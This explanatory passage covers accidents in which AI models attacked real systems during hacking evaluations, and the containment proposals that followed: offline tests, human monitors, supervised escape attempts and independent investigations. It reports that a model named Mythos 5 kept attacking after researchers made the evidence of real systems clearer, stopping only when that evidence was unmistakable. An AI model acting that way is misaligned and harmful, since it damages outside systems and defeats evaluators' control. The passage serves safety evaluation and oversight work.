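The accidents also led to new exploratory work. To find out why its models had acted as they did, Anthropic re-ran them on old records with the evidence changed, and compared their internal activity with what they wrote. It concedes that its pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether the model was in a simulation or on the real internet. It has since added one. More open-ended testing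 might have revealed the problem earlier, so a regime that discouraged such testing could make accidents more likely.

### Proposals for safer tests

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to certain containment practices. By default, tests should have no internet access, and the evaluator should confirm this before each one. The evaluator should check that the problem has a solution, tell the model what is off limits and have a monitor ready to stop the test. These practices do not apply to people who use models with the normal safeguards, such as Fable 5.

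One of the practices is itself exploratory research. Before an evaluation begins, the model should try to escape from the test environment, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. A successful escape would be a reason to repair the environment under a containment rule, but evidence against the developer under ControlAI's proposed ban.

AISI has adopted similar measures, including live monitoring and checks that problems are solvable. It still allows internet access if staff can justify it for a particular test. Anthropic will also consider exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. Allowing exceptions seems better than a complete ban, since some questions about hacking ability depend on what a model does with real tools.

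Each developer can currently set its own conditions, so an evaluator that works for several may have to follow several sets of rules. A common standard would reduce this burden. In August OpenAI announced that it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to discuss shared practices, and that Irregular was writing a paper on how to contain hacking tests. Irregular knows better than most what can go wrong, but its clients and competitors should also have a say, because a standard based on one firm's environment could spread that firm's mistakes.

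METR has proposed independent investigations after serious accidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether the model had tried to deceive anyone, whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fix would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks and wide access to its records, and has permitted staff to share confidential information. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and their work did not cover OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack.

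Anthropic's account shows why the extra time is useful. In July it described its accidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models. It thought the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. After more experiments, it concluded that the models tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made that evidence clearer, and stopped only when they made it unmistakable. Under a rule that required only a prompt report, Anthropic would have reported its first explanation, and other evaluators might have thought they only needed to check their internet connections.
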